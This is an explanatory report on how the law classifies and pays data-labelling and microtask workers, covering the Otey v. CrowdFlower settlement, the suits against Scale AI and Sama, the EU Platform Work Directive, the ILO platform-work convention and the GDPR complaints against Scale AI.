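Data workers could count as either contractors or employees. They can often choose their hours and work for competitors, which suggests that they are contractors. The case for treating them as employees is that the firm typically sets the price, the instructions and the time limit, and that labelling is central to the business of a company that sells labelled data.

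California uses a stricter "ABC test" for most work. A worker is an employee unless the firm proves that it doesn't control how the worker does the job, that the work is outside the firm's usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition would be hard for a data-labelling company to meet, but easier for a bakery that wants its receipts typed out.

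Employee status would not guarantee higher pay. Federal law allows piece rates as long as a week's pay, divided by the hours worked, reaches the minimum wage, so whether the pay is legal depends on which hours count. The pay of the worker in the receipts example would be legal if only typing counted ($8.55 an hour), but not if searching also counted ($6.22), or if both searching and returned tasks did ($4.56).

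American courts generally treat waiting as work if the employer restricts workers so much that they can't use the time for themselves. Someone who must stay at the screen has a better claim to pay than someone who checks a phone for new tasks. On a platform with many requesters, a court would also have to decide which of them owed the worker for the time spent searching for tasks.

EU countries have their own definitions of an employee, but the EU's Court of Justice asks whether a person works under another's direction in return for pay. Crowd workers can meet such a test. In 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations through an app was an employee. He could refuse any job, but the app's system of levels rewarded people for accepting jobs continuously.

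### *Otey v. CrowdFlower*

The best-documented American case about pay for microtasks began in October 2012. Christopher Otey and Mary Greth had worked on Mechanical Turk for CrowdFlower, which split its customers' projects into small tasks such as checking business listings. They alleged that the company had misclassified them as contractors and paid them less than the federal and Oregon minimum wages. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *Crowdsourced Workers*, the complaint alleged that they earned $2 to $3 an hour, which is close to what researchers later measured on Mechanical Turk.

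CrowdFlower said its workers were contractors. According to *The Sub-Subminimum Wage* in In These Times, the company's chief executive, Lukas Biewald, had nonetheless said in a 2010 interview that he thought there should be a minimum wage. The magazine also reports that CrowdFlower offered Otey $2,148 and Greth $15,000 to settle, and that both refused.

*Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ended in a settlement. The judge rejected two versions before approving a third in July 2015. CrowdFlower and its two founders agreed to pay $585,507, of which about $297,673 was for workers. Most of the rest was for lawyers and the administrative costs of finding and paying an estimated 19,992 people. Penton (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd In Min. Wage Suit*, reports that the judge approved some changes in January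 2016 that left the total unchanged.

The 2015 order gives no hourly wages, but it does allow an estimate of total earnings. Each worker's share was proportional to what they had earned from CrowdFlower's tasks on Mechanical Turk since October 2009, and only people who had earned at least $5 qualified. The parties expected awards to range from $2.09 to $3,230.49. If the smallest award went to someone who had earned almost exactly $5, then:

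- Payment per dollar earned: $2.09 / $5.00 = about 42 cents
- Total earnings of the group: $297,673 / 0.418 = about $712,000
- Average earnings: $712,000 / 19,992 = about $36
- Earnings of the best-paid worker: $3,230.49 / 0.418 = about $7,700

So most people had done very little work for CrowdFlower, while at least one had earned thousands of dollars. The same lopsided pattern appears in the Crowd Workers logs.

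Without knowing the hours worked, nobody can tell how much of the alleged underpayment the settlement covered. At $2.50 an hour, the middle of the alleged range, workers would have fallen $1.90 short of the minimum wage for every dollar they earned. A payment of 42 cents per dollar earned would cover about 22% of that shortfall.

The size of a settlement doesn't show whether the claims were valid. Otey and Greth's lawyers acknowledged that they could lose at several stages. Both sides also argued that CrowdFlower couldn't afford a large judgment, and the court agreed, based on an accountant's sealed statement about the company's finances.

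The court never decided whether the workers were employees. It found only that there was a genuine dispute, and the settlement did not require CrowdFlower to change how it paid people. (An earlier motion had said that the deal would give crowd workers "immediate protection". The plaintiffs later called this a clerical error.)

Even identifying the workers was difficult. The parties had to subpoena names and addresses from Mechanical Turk, and they left out people who had done CrowdFlower's tasks through other sites because they couldn't reasonably identify them. After more than two years, only one person besides Otey and Greth had joined the case, so the final plan was to post cheques to everyone on the list.

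### Lawsuits since 2024

Workers have made similar allegations against newer firms. In December 2024, Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misclassified workers on its Outlier platform as contractors and underpaid them. Amber Rogowicz brought a second suit with similar claims a month later. Scale AI denied wrongdoing. The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale AI complied with the federal wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025. That same month, a proposed class action accused Surge AI of misclassifying its data workers and so denying them wages and benefits.

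Similar accusations have arisen outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes claims of underpayment and wage theft against the companies that manage data work, citing the example of a British student who answered an Outlier advertisement. The complaints are evidence of what workers dispute, such as their status and unpaid time, but they don't establish what a typical worker earned, since lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong stories.

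In Kenya, the best-known cases involve people who moderated Facebook posts for outsourcing firms. Moderation is different work from labelling AI training data, but one of these firms, Sama, did both in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, alleging irregular pay and union-busting, among other things. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed against the company, without deciding whether the pay was lawful.

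The ruling could still make evidence about pay easier to get. If workers can sue the client as well as the outsourcing firm, they have a better chance of obtaining the contract between the two, which shows how much the client paid. So far the most useful figure of this kind has come from Time magazine, which reported that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour for work that Sama paid some of its staff less than $2 an hour to do.

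### Why so little evidence becomes public

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over contracts, payment records and time logs that it wouldn't give a researcher. In the United States, lawyers usually get these during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must share evidence. But these documents don't automatically become public. Outsiders mostly see what the parties quote in open court, and few cases get that far.

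Many workers can't take disputes to court because their contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, usually in a closed hearing. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers can use arbitration clauses to make workers bring their claims individually.

Microtask workers may be owed too little to make individual arbitration worthwhile. The average person in the CrowdFlower settlement had earned about $36. At $2.50 an hour, that would be about 14 hours' work, paid about $68 less than the federal minimum wage. Few people would go through arbitration for $68, but the same shortfall for 20,000 people comes to almost $1.4 million. A contractor at an expert marketplace who lost weeks of pay would have more reason to bring a claim alone, but the arbitrator's decision would probably stay private.

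Settlements can also keep pay records out of public view. In the CrowdFlower case, the law required a judge to approve the deal, and the judge explained the terms in detail. Without that requirement, the public might not have learned even the range of payments.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to make it easier for workers to challenge their employment status. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Actual practice, including the use of software to monitor or manage workers, counts for more than the wording of the contract.

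The presumption is weaker than the one the European Commission proposed in 2021. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) explains that negotiators replaced an EU-wide presumption with a duty on each country to create its own, based on its own definition of employment. The same data worker could therefore be an employee in one country and a contractor in another. For contracts that began before December 2, 2026 and continued after it, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so it won't help workers claim back pay for earlier work.

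Some of the directive's other rules apply to contractors too. If an automated system makes or supports a decision not to pay for work, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

The most useful rule for measuring pay lets public authorities and workers' representatives ask a platform for the average weekly hours and average income of its regular workers in each country. If a platform reports averages of 12 hours and €60 a week, those workers earn an average of €5 an hour, weighted by hours worked. This would be a big improvement on company statements that give an hourly rate without explaining it.

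The averages don't show how many people earn less than the minimum wage, and they leave out people who work only occasionally. The directive's reporting rule also doesn't specify whether hours worked include time spent waiting or searching. If workers average €60 for 12 hours of paid time, they earn €5 an hour, but if they spend another four hours looking for tasks, they earn €3.75. Platforms must provide the figures on request, but they don't have to publish them.

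The directive covers work done in the EU, even for a foreign platform, so it doesn't help data workers in Kenya or India. It also depends on national laws, which most countries have not finished. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive.

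Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistleblower law late. Until a country passes its law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

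### The International Labour Organization's convention

The ILO adopted its Convention on platform work on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to EPLO (2026), an international public law organisation whose representatives attended.

Governments that ratify the Convention must ensure that platforms pay all workers, including contractors, on time and in full, and give them clear information about their pay and any deductions. But "in full" means only what the law or the contract already entitles them to. The minimum wage guarantee covers only employees, so a contractor who accepts ten cents for a task is owed ten cents, however long the task takes.

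The ILO Convention leaves governments to decide who counts as an employee, guided mainly by the facts of the work and how the worker is paid. Unlike the EU directive, the Convention doesn't presume employment or require platforms to report average hours and income. Governments can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are "special problems of a substantial nature". They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company might argue that this includes its pay data.

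### The data access complaints against Scale AI

Workers, including contractors, may also be able to get pay records through data access requests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of Outlier workers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and identity checks. The complaints also allege that Scale AI never answered the workers' requests for their data, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

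If a regulator upheld this part of a complaint, it could order Scale AI to hand over the data. That should include payments to the worker and any task times, suspensions or refusals to pay recorded under their name, and it might include activity between tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes allegations that trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab reportedly found that this data could be used to replay a whole work session. Such detailed records would show time spent reading instructions or waiting for a page to load, which the Mechanical Turk plugins mostly missed or left out.

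The data would go to the workers who asked for it, not to the public. Five people's files can't show what 900,000 people earned, but they would show which data Scale AI keeps, and other workers could then request their own. If a few hundred workers shared their files with researchers, those files could form the first large set of task-by-task pay records from a major AI data platform. Like the users of the Crowd Workers plugin, these volunteers might not be typical, but their files would show exact payments, including bonuses.

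The case could take a long time. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case, and authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria may reach different decisions at different times. A regulator could also uphold the complaint about tracking and order Scale AI to delete the logs that would reveal unpaid time. A worker's personal data probably wouldn't include what the client paid for the work, so even a worker with a complete file would know their wage but not what share of the client's payment it was.
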